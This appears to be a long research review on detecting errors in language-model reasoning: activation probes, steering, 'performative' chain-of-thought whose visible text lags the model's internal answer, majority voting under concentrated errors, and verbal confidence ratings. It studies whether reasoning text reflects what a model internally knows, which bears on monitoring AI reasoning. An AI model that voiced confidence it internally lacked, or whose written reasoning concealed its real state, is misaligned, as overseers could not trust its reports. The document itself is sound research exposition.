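In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues claim that models detect their own reasoning errors internally while expressing confidence in the result. Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, was an ordinary language model prompted to write numbered steps. A linear probe trained on 100 MATH-500 problems predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether a trace was wrong.

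That figure is for finished traces, although the abstract reports it alongside the claim that the signal is present from the first step. After the first step, the AUROC was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.84) on only 89 traces, compared with 0.80 for the same traces when finished. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, the AUROC was 0.69 after the first step and 0.85 for finished traces.

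The text gave little sign of the errors. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating out of 5, wrong traces averaged 4.55 and right ones 4.87. A classifier based on word frequencies in the first step had an AUROC of 0.59, which was 0.20 below the probe's, and the researchers treat this gap as information that the model conceals. But word frequencies are a crude summary of a text, and the classifier was not given the problem, which the activations reflect. Kirin trained a language model to predict correctness from the visible text, and it did about as well as the probe across questions. A better text classifier may therefore be able to detect much of what a probe detects.

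The figures for finished traces may also be high because the probes could detect when the generation limit had cut a trace off. The limit was 512 or 1,024 tokens depending on the experiment, and a trace that stops in mid-sentence would be easy to recognise from its last token. Qwen2.5-72B solved only about a third of the problems, slightly fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, yet its probe had the highest AUROC, 0.98 in cross-validation. Such low accuracy in the largest model suggests that many traces failed for reasons other than bad reasoning.

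The researchers checked whether the probe was only measuring problem difficulty. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces of the same problem. On Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both kinds, and the average error score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for right ones. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was much smaller, 0.50 against 0.45. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, right traces scored slightly higher than wrong ones, but only 14 problems were usable and the difference was not statistically significant. The check used finished traces, so it is not evidence for the first-step result.

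### Testing whether the signal affects the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues changed the activations in two ways to test whether the signal causes errors. The first was steering. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's coefficient vector, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards error, they replaced each activation vector $h$ during generation with

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the part of $h$ that lies along the error direction, and a larger $\alpha$ reverses it. If that part caused errors, accuracy should rise. On the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, and fell to 47% at the strongest setting. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 60% to at most 64%.

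The second test was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers took problems that the model solved only some of the time and inserted activations from a correct trace into a new generation. On the smaller model, full replacement cut accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new activations cut it to zero. They concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

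The patching result is weak evidence for that conclusion because the blended activations made the output incoherent, so the result can't be used to tell whether the error signal matters. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The reported percentages fit a sample of 15, so the gain may be only two answers, but the intervention didn't clearly fail. Yuan and colleagues also asked the model to revise answers that the probe had flagged, which lowered accuracy by three points, and tried to pick the best of several traces by probe score. Those two experiments test whether the probe is useful and have little bearing on causation.

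The steering result agrees with what Nwadike and colleagues found in their small puzzle model. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, where they trained directions by comparing right and wrong traces only within the same question and at the same relative stage of the solution. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along these directions raised accuracy from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH-500, a gain of eight problems out of the 150 tested. On a logic task, steering corrected 58% of the wrong answers but also made 18% of the right answers wrong, so accuracy rose by little more than a point. The baseline in each case was unsteered generation, and steering with a random vector of the same size would be a useful further control.

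The two sets of results may be compatible. A direction trained across different problems could mostly encode how hard a problem is, and removing that information wouldn't make the problem easier. A direction trained within each question can't rely on difficulty, so it is more likely to reflect something the model could do differently.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer GSM8K problems immediately, and it got only 8.7% right. They then patched in the activations of one token from a written-out solution to the same problem. For 99.5% of problems, at least one such patch produced the right answer, even though only 84.6% of the written solutions were right. Patches from the first quarter of the solution worked most often.

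Activations from a failed trace can therefore help the model reach the right answer. But the researchers tried every token at about half of the model's layers, and they needed to know the answer to find the patches that worked. Many successful patches also made the model write out its reasoning, so they may have transferred a tendency to work step by step more than a solution to the problem.

### When the final answer becomes readable

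In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted which answer a model would give, whether right or wrong. Most of the team work at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. They tested the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the general knowledge test MMLU.

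Three methods estimated the reasoning model's final answer at each point in a trace. A probe predicted it from the activations. Forced answering cut the trace off at that point and made the model choose an option immediately. A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the reasoning model seemed to be settling on, if any.

They used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token when combining the tokens' vectors. On MMLU-Redux, it identified R1's eventual answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe on single tokens did so only 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

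On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering performed well above chance from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could predict the answer from the text. In 215 of 522 R1 traces, the probe's confidence in an answer was at least 90% from start to finish. The researchers call such reasoning performative. They explain in *Reasoning Theater*, a summary on Goodfire's website, that the word refers to a mismatch between text and activations and does not imply deception.

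On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods started with low accuracy for R1 and improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The probe had been trained only on MMLU-Redux, so poor transfer could explain some of its low early accuracy, but forced answering needs no training and showed the same pattern. The contrast between the two test sets was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's average accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one, probably because smaller models can recall fewer of the answers.

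An answer that is readable early can still be wrong, so this probe doesn't detect errors by itself. But the finding suggests one way an early correctness forecast could work on recall questions, since the answer may already be settled when the reasoning begins. This is much less likely in mathematics. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-3B had to answer GSM8K problems after each step of its solution. Accuracy was 1.5% with no steps, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution.

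On GSM8K, He and colleagues cut reasoning traces early, added "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. Almost none were right, yet a probe reading the same early points predicted with high AUROC whether the model would eventually answer correctly. The probe must therefore rely mostly on something other than an answer the model could already give.

### A coming error or a hard problem

The activations may reflect something about the particular attempt, such as a bad choice of method, that will later produce an error. They may instead reflect how hard the problem is for the model, which depends on the prompt and not on the attempt. Either would produce a high AUROC across problems. If the attempt is bad, it is worth abandoning it and starting again, but if the problem is too hard, a new attempt will probably fail as well.

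To test whether a probe detects more than problem difficulty, a researcher can sample many traces for each problem, cut them all at the same point and compute the probe's within-question AUROC. If the probe detects only difficulty, this AUROC will be 0.5.

Bulut ran this experiment in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, using a public collection of 256 R1-Distill-Qwen-7B traces for each of 128 MATH problems. The probe closely followed David's method. For the within-question test, Bulut used the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong traces, which accounted for 94% of all failures.

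| Tokens read | AUROC across problems | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 128 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

After four tokens, the pooled result matches David's, but the probe can't distinguish traces that will succeed from traces that will fail on the same problem. The within-question result was indistinguishable from chance at all ten cuts. The pooled result also falls quickly, and Bulut suggests that the probe detects leftover information from the prompt, which fades as the model writes. David's probe kept its AUROC near 0.8 for much longer. This could be because the models differ, or because of the 512-token limit, if David's probe was predicting length.

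He and colleagues found a similar drop further into the trace. They sampled 32 traces per question from four models and read the activations 15% of the way through. On average, AUROC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 within them on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH-500, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on the logic task. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was an exception on GSM8K, with 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them, but it fell from 0.65 to 0.51 on MATH-500.

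A probe trained across problems might overlook a weaker signal about the attempt because difficulty predicts the label so well. Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's average activations before training. The within-question AUROC was still at chance after four tokens and reached only 0.56 after 32 tokens. Separate probes for each problem did well on three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three, the failed traces were a quarter to a sixth as long as the successful ones, because the model had sometimes answered with hardly any reasoning. An early probe can catch that kind of failure, but it was rare, since the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

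Kirin provides the strongest evidence for an early signal about the attempt itself. On a logic task, Kirin's probe predicted correctness even with the question held fixed, and the first tokens of the reasoning were more predictive than the prompt. When Kirin repeated the test on another checkpoint, the probe scored the right answer higher in 57% of 102 pairs. The interval of 46% to 67% includes the 50% expected by chance, so it is unclear whether the probe works on that checkpoint.

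Differences between attempts are much easier to detect near the end of the reasoning. When He and colleagues trained a scorer within questions and applied it to the last stage before the answer, its within-question AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.87 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It is less clear where in a long trace the signal appears, because Bulut's last cut was at 512 tokens and such traces run to many thousands.

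## Voting over several traces, and what happens when the errors agree

A probe that reads the first few hundred tokens usually can't tell a trace that will succeed from one that will fail on the same problem. Majority voting compares only the final answers of finished traces. It works only if the model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones.

### The voting rule

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for ordinary language models prompted to reason step by step. If $m$ traces end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the vote returns

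$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if trace $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$. The winner only needs more votes than any other answer, not more than half, despite the method's name.

Voting over 40 traces per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The lower figure is for a single solution per problem, in which the model always chose the most probable next token.

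Wang and colleagues hypothesized that voting improves accuracy because different correct solutions to a problem all end in the same answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree. The right answer could then win even if most traces were wrong. They also found that the vote share was strongly correlated with accuracy and suggested using it as a measure of uncertainty.

### Choices in running a vote

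Extra traces add nothing unless they differ. Users control this mainly through the temperature. Raising it makes the model more likely to choose less probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so every trace is the same. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 for two of their models and 0.7 for the other two, and found that the exact setting mattered little. They also tried voting over the output of beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations, but this did worse than random sampling because the outputs were too similar.

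Voting over two traces is no more accurate than using one. If the model is right with probability $p$, both traces are right with probability $p^2$, and exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$. In the second case the vote is tied and a random choice is right half the time, so the overall chance of a right answer is $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 traces, which gave most of the benefit in their tests.

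The number of traces can also vary by problem. After each trace, *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimates the odds that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often with unlimited sampling, allowing for answers that haven't appeared yet. It stops sampling when the odds pass a threshold. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of 3 traces per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and an average of about 10 matched a fixed 100. The saving in tokens was smaller, because the method stops early mainly on easy problems, where traces are short. Stopping means only that more traces probably wouldn't change the winner, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will also reach the threshold quickly.

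A program that counts votes has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. Otherwise, the votes for a right answer may be split between the two forms, and a wrong answer may win. For free-form text, *Universal Self-Consistency with Large Language Models* (2023) replaces the count with a language model that picks the response most consistent with the others.

Some traces contain no usable answer, often because they ran into the token limit. If four of eight traces agree and three have no answer, the vote share is 4/8 when every trace counts and 4/5 when the unusable ones are dropped. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, dropped them. On one problem, 33 of 65 traces had no usable answer, and counting these as votes for a separate answer changed whether voting helped or hurt.

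Ties also need a rule that doesn't depend on the correct answer. Bahuguna's code returned whichever tied option came first in the alphabet, which gave one model an accuracy of 36.9% on a set of 198 problems. Breaking the ties at random 5,000 times gave accuracies from 36.2% to 38.3%. Each vote used 64 traces, and ties are more common with fewer traces.

### What more traces can't fix

The vote share is an estimate of how often the model gives an answer. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split its expected squared error into two parts. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a particular answer, $\hat{p}$ the answer's share of $n$ traces, and $y$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

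$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p}-y)^2\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p-y)^2$$

The first term is the estimation error, which comes from having only $n$ traces. The second is the model error, which doesn't depend on $n$.

If $p$ is 0.6 and there are eight traces, the estimation error is 0.6 × 0.4 / 8 = 0.03. Its square root is about 0.17, so the vote share is often well away from 0.6. A share of 4/8 or 6/8 is nearly as likely as 5/8. The model error is 0.16 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, for a total of 0.19 or 0.39. With 64 traces, the estimation error falls below 0.004, but the total is still at least 0.16 or 0.36, because even with unlimited traces the vote share would be 0.6 whether or not the answer is right.

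The formula applies to an answer chosen before sampling. A vote picks the most common answer after sampling, and that answer's share of the traces tends to be slightly higher than the model's true rate for it, especially with few traces.

### Wrong answers that scatter and wrong answers that agree

Whether voting returns the right answer depends on both how common the wrong answers are and how they are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.4. Its errors might be spread over five wrong answers, each with probability 0.12, or concentrated on two, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1.

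The table shows how often a vote would return the right answer. The calculation follows the formula in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), which averages over every possible set of vote counts and breaks ties at random. The figures for 64 traces are approximate.

| Traces | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 39% | 43% |
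| 8 | 68% | 38% | 53% |
| 64 | over 99% | 20% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Voting turns a model that is usually wrong into one that is nearly always right if its errors are scattered, but if they are concentrated, each additional trace makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Komiyama and colleagues prove the general result behind the last row. With enough traces, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right.

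The last column is for a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of problem. Accuracy rises at first because it improves quickly on the scattered problems, then falls as it slowly gets worse on the concentrated ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which accuracy followed this pattern as the number of calls to the model grew. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that more samples don't guarantee steady improvement.

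The two cases differ in the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random, are the same. In the scattered case, each wrong answer accounts for a fifth of the errors, so the probability is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. In the concentrated case, it is (0.5/0.6)² + (0.1/0.6)², or about 0.72. Voting can still succeed when this probability is high. If the model were right 70% of the time, the right answer would win with enough traces even if every error were identical.

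### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, published in September 2026, Althoubi measured this probability in real models and asked whether reasoning changes it. Althoubi used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have a setting that turns the long chain of thought on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two would also differ in training data and often in size. With reasoning off, the Qwen3 models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem on average, compared with about 6,300 with it on.

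The problems came from MATH-500, AIME, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AMC, a competition that students take before AIME. Each model answered every problem eight times at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per trace. The study has 74,944 samples. Half come from the two Qwen3 models in their two modes, and the rest from four other models that Althoubi used to check whether the pattern was specific to Qwen3.

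For each problem, Althoubi took the $n$ wrong answers and counted how many times each one, $a$, appeared. If that count is $n_a$, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the share of pairs of wrong answers that match. If five wrong answers split three to two, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. In the invented example from the first section, all five wrong traces gave 204, so the index is 1. A problem needs at least two wrong answers to have an index, and the study averages the index over all such problems.

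The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. The two right-hand columns give the results of a control described below.

| Test set | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Same problems, on / off | Problems in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.46 / 0.37 | 21 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.30 | 19 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 28 |
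| AIME | 32B | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 28 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.14 | 12 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.59 | 0.16 | not reported | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.64 | 94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.62 | 60 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.68 | 47 |

The high values on GPQA-Diamond are partly due to its format. Each question has only three wrong options, so two wrong answers would match a third of the time even if errors were spread evenly. The format can't explain the gap between the modes, since both choose from the same options.

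With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model made two or more errors on only 25 MATH-500 problems, compared with 117 with reasoning off. The first comparison therefore averaged over different problems for each mode, and the reasoning mode's problems were harder. To control for this difference in accuracy, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. AMC at 32 billion parameters was excluded because only seven problems qualified. In all nine remaining comparisons, the index was still higher with reasoning on, by a median of 0.12.

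If reasoning had no effect, ten results in the same direction would have a probability of about one in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the ten comparisons involve only two models and aren't fully independent. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero in only six of the ten original comparisons and three of the nine controlled ones. The other four models add some support. On MATH-500, every model with reasoning had a higher index than every model without it, but there were exceptions on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

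In the study, reasoning also cut the number of distinct answers on the three open-ended test sets to 43–65% of the number without it. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

Mistakes in an answer key could also raise the index. If the key is wrong and the model gives the correct answer all eight times, these count as eight identical errors, and this would happen more often in the more accurate mode. Such mistakes matter most on MATH-500, where the reasoning mode fails on so few problems that a handful of wrong keys would change the average. They are a less likely explanation on AIME, whose whole-number answers are easy to check.

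### Why voting loses so little from this

Voting should help reasoning models less if their errors are more concentrated. Results on MATH-500 seem to fit this prediction. Voting over eight traces instead of using one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four models with reasoning and 3.5 points for the four without.

Althoubi rejects this comparison because the reasoning models had much less room to improve. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B went from 94.8% to 96.4%, a gain of 1.6 out of a possible 5.2 points, or 31%. With reasoning off, it went from 84.4% to 89.4%, a gain of 5.0 out of a possible 15.6 points, or 32%. Averaged over four models each, the proportions were 25.0% with reasoning and 24.9% without. On the other four test sets, the reasoning models achieved a larger share of the possible improvement, 16% compared with 9%.

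The available room overstates how much voting could gain, because it includes problems that no trace solved, which voting can't recover. Oracle accuracy, the share of problems that at least one trace solved, would be a fairer limit. Still, the correction is large enough to show that the raw gains mostly reflect how close each model was to 100% accuracy.

Reasoning also reduces the number of problems on which the distribution of errors can affect the vote. How the errors are distributed can matter only when half or fewer of the traces are right, because an answer given by more than half the traces always wins. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the traces were right on 13.6% of problems with reasoning on and on 36.9% with it off. For the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME, turning reasoning on lowered the share from 80% to 17%.

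Within that smaller group, concentration may still make the vote less likely to find the right answer. Althoubi looked at problems where at least one trace was right but fewer than half were. The vote found the right answer in 9.8% of these cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant, and reasoning models produce few such problems to test. Weighting the votes by confidence signals didn't significantly improve on a plain vote in any of Althoubi's 280 tests.

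When tokens are limited, these results favour reasoning over voting without it. On MATH-500, one reasoning trace from Qwen3-8B used about 5,300 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time. A vote over eight traces without reasoning used about 9,600 tokens and was right 89.4% of the time.

### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna studied voting where it is most likely to fail, with small models on difficult questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, neither of them a reasoning model, answered each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-trace vote with that of a single trace.

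Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy over all 198 questions, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

These results are compatible because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. If the right answer has probability 0.1 and a wrong answer leads, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. The loss always stays below about 50 points, because a right answer with more than half the probability would win. But with four options, a right answer can lead with a probability only a little above 0.25, and voting can then add nearly 75 points. The largest losses Bahuguna observed were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

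The share of questions on which voting hurts is therefore a poor measure of overall harm, because a fall from 2% to zero counts as much as one from 47% to zero. The average matters more to someone who wants the most right answers over a whole set, while the share matters to someone who takes a large majority as evidence that a particular answer is right. When at least three quarters of a model's traces agreed, their answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

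The average gain is also less reliable than it looks. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151. Qwen's whole gain came from the first 47, which were easier. The published figures imply that voting raised Qwen's accuracy on those from about 42% to 53%. On the other 151, its accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. Llama did improve on the 151, from 25.2% to 30.5%.

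If users could tell in advance when voting would hurt, they could rely on a single trace for those questions. Choosing the best number of traces for each question, with the answers known, would have given Qwen an accuracy of 48.6%. Some of that is luck, because the same samples were used to choose the number and to measure the result. Bahuguna estimates that the achievable improvement over a single trace is 10 to 12 points, not 14. A practical rule based on agreement drew eight traces, accepted their answer if at least 75% agreed and otherwise voted over 64. It used about a third fewer traces than always voting over 64, but was no more accurate (36.8% compared with 36.9%).

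Later versions of the paper kept the two headline percentages but changed much of the interpretation. The first version said that two such rules, one based on agreement and one on token-level uncertainty, both failed because the model's confidence didn't track correctness. The second version withdrew this explanation. The uncertainty rule had averaged over about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna now doesn't explain why the agreement rule failed. Althoubi proposes error concentration as the reason, which is plausible, although Althoubi's main comparison is between modes of different models.

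The second version also measured confidence at the answer token. Even traces that disagreed with the leading answer typically gave their own option odds of more than 700 million to one over the next most likely option. Across questions, right answers had high confidence slightly more often than wrong ones. Within a question, there was no detectable difference, so this confidence couldn't help choose between conflicting traces.

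The third version withdrew the three verdicts from a test of a method that uses a few samples to estimate the best number of traces. When Bahuguna reran the test with 20 different random draws, none of the verdicts held often enough to count as reproduced.

Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models but couldn't get usable results from a commercial service on a small budget. One model wasn't available, and the others often used up the token limit before answering. The study therefore didn't measure the share of questions on which voting hurts a reasoning model. Althoubi's data suggest it would be lower than for non-reasoning models. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, turning reasoning on reduced the share of questions with fewer than half the traces right from 47% to 34%. Across Althoubi's four reasoning models, voting over eight traces raised average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 5.3 points.

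### Making the errors less alike

Another response to concentrated errors is to vary what produces the traces. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics by giving each trace a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. The paper reports that the idea doesn't work. It also gives a formula for how much independent evidence $N$ traces provide when their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

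$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.3, eight traces are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. This correlation depends only on whether each trace is wrong, not on which wrong answer it gives. It would therefore be the same for the scattered and concentrated cases in the earlier table, although voting succeeds when the errors are scattered and fails when they are concentrated. The collision index is a better guide to whether a vote can recover the right answer.

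Mixing different models has had more success, because two models may favour different wrong answers. Komiyama and colleagues estimated that, with voting over unlimited traces, GPT-OSS-20B would score 90.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and a weaker model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, would score 73.0%. Together they reached 93.3%, one more problem than the stronger model alone. The benefit is less reliable when each model's weight in the vote is chosen on other problems. They set the weights for 165 combinations of three models on AIME 2024 and tested them on AIME 2025. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 combinations and did worse in the other 59.

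Mixing models may also become less useful as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for pairs of accurate models and for pairs that share a developer or base architecture.

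## Asking a reasoning model how confident it is

Stated confidence applies to a single trace, unlike the vote share, so it could be low even when every trace gives the same wrong answer. It is also the easiest signal to collect, because the user only adds a line to the prompt and reads the reply.

### Ways of asking

The request for a confidence rating can go in the original prompt or in a second turn. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put it in the original prompt, which told models that they were answering trivia questions and added, "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, used a second turn in which they showed each model its own trace and answer, asked how confident it was, and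 allowed only an integer from 0 to 100 as the reply.

When asking for confidence in a second turn, the user can include the reasoning trace or only the question and final answer. A model that sees the trace can consider a failed check or an abandoned method, but it may also rate a wrong answer highly because the argument for it reads well. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, also asked in a separate step, and left the trace visible when testing reasoning models. Each of these studies used only one arrangement, and their models and questions differed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of asking in a separate turn or of showing the trace.

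A model can state its confidence as a number, a verbal class or a yes/no judgement. A common class scale has ten steps from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the confidence range. Kumaran tested numbers and classes on four models that weren't using long reasoning. Numbers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, and classes with 0.53 to 0.65. The format did matter in one case, Gemma 4 31B on MMLU-Pro questions. When asked for a number, it replied 100 more than 98% of the time, so its answers could hardly be ranked by confidence, but its replies on the class scale still varied.

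Cacioli got much worse results with a ten-class scale. Five of the seven models tested answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly with the numeric prompt, but all five fell below 5% with the class prompt. The other two rarely gave a reply that the software could read. The class prompt, as printed in the paper, refers to "the answer above" but has no instruction to answer the question, so many models may have replied with only a class. Kumaran's models had already answered when they received the rating request, so it couldn't affect their answers, which is a good reason to put an elaborate scale in a second turn.

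The yes/no self-judgement takes its score from the probability of "yes", so it avoids the model's tendency to give only a few round numbers. It may work less well if the model reasons at length before replying. Kumaran notes that the probabilities a reasoning model assigns to its final answer are usually close to 0 or 1, because the chain of thought has already determined that answer. The probability of "yes" after a second chain of thought could be close to 0 or 1 for the same reason.

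### Averaging over several traces

A user who samples several traces gets one rating for each. Let $a_i$ be the answer of trace $i$, $c_i$ its stated confidence and $\hat{a}$ the winner of the vote. The average over the traces that gave the winning answer is

$$\bar{c}(\hat{a}) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = \hat{a})\, c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = \hat{a})}$$

The numerator is the sum of the winning traces' ratings, and the denominator is the number of those traces. Suppose three of five traces give the answer 12, with ratings of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and two give 15, with ratings of 0.60 and 0.50. The vote returns 12 with an average confidence of 0.85. Averaging all five ratings would give 0.73, but two of those ratings are for 15, which lost the vote.

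The average over winning traces doesn't depend on how many traces disagreed. It would still be 0.85 if all five had answered 12 with similar ratings, but the vote share would rise from 0.6 to 1. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues gave their classifier the average, lowest value and standard deviation of all the ratings for a question.

Averaging smooths out more when a model's ratings for the same question vary more. In tests, the average standard deviation of these ratings was about 13 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, but only about 1 point for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMLU-Pro, where more ratings would add almost nothing.

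### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence before it starts to reason. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that this is an estimate of a different quantity. If $x$ is the problem, $z$ the chain of thought and $\hat{y}$ the answer, the two quantities are

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{right} \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{right} \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

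The first is the model's success rate on the problem, which is the same for every trace. The second is the chance that this particular answer is right, which in the invented example from the first section should be high for a trace ending in 73 and low for one ending in 204.

Finlay and colleagues at Cohere Labs tested the difference on reasoning models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model to state the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, one before reasoning and the other after answering. On 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.68 before reasoning and 0.79 after answering. The larger model's was 0.51 before and 0.79 after. Both versions had the same training target, so the gain probably comes from the trace and answer that the model had available when it gave its rating.

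CALIBER trains a model to give both estimates in one response. It trains the first to match the success rate on the problem and the second to match the outcome of that trace. The table gives the average confidence for right and wrong answers after this training.

| Test set | Model | Before, right / wrong | After, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 0.785 / 0.626 | 0.835 / 0.545 |
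| Mathematics | 30B | 0.936 / 0.912 | 0.868 / 0.646 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7B | 0.528 / 0.510 | 0.466 / 0.408 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30B | 0.890 / 0.888 | 0.648 / 0.504 |

In every row, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is wider after reasoning. The larger model's average confidence on GPQA-Diamond also fell from about 0.89 before reasoning to about 0.59 after, close to the 58% of answers it got right.

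The comparison makes the later estimate look somewhat better than it is, because the larger model's earlier estimate was poor even as a measure of difficulty. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model started with a confidence of about 0.88 but got only 5% right. The averages also combine different problems, so part of the wider gap could arise because working through a problem reveals that it is hard, which would lower the model's confidence in right and wrong attempts alike.

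### Ratings near the maximum

Models without such training tend to give nearly every answer a very high confidence rating. Cacioli measured this in a pre-registered study, with hypotheses and thresholds made public before the data were collected. Seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions. Only one, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was a reasoning model.

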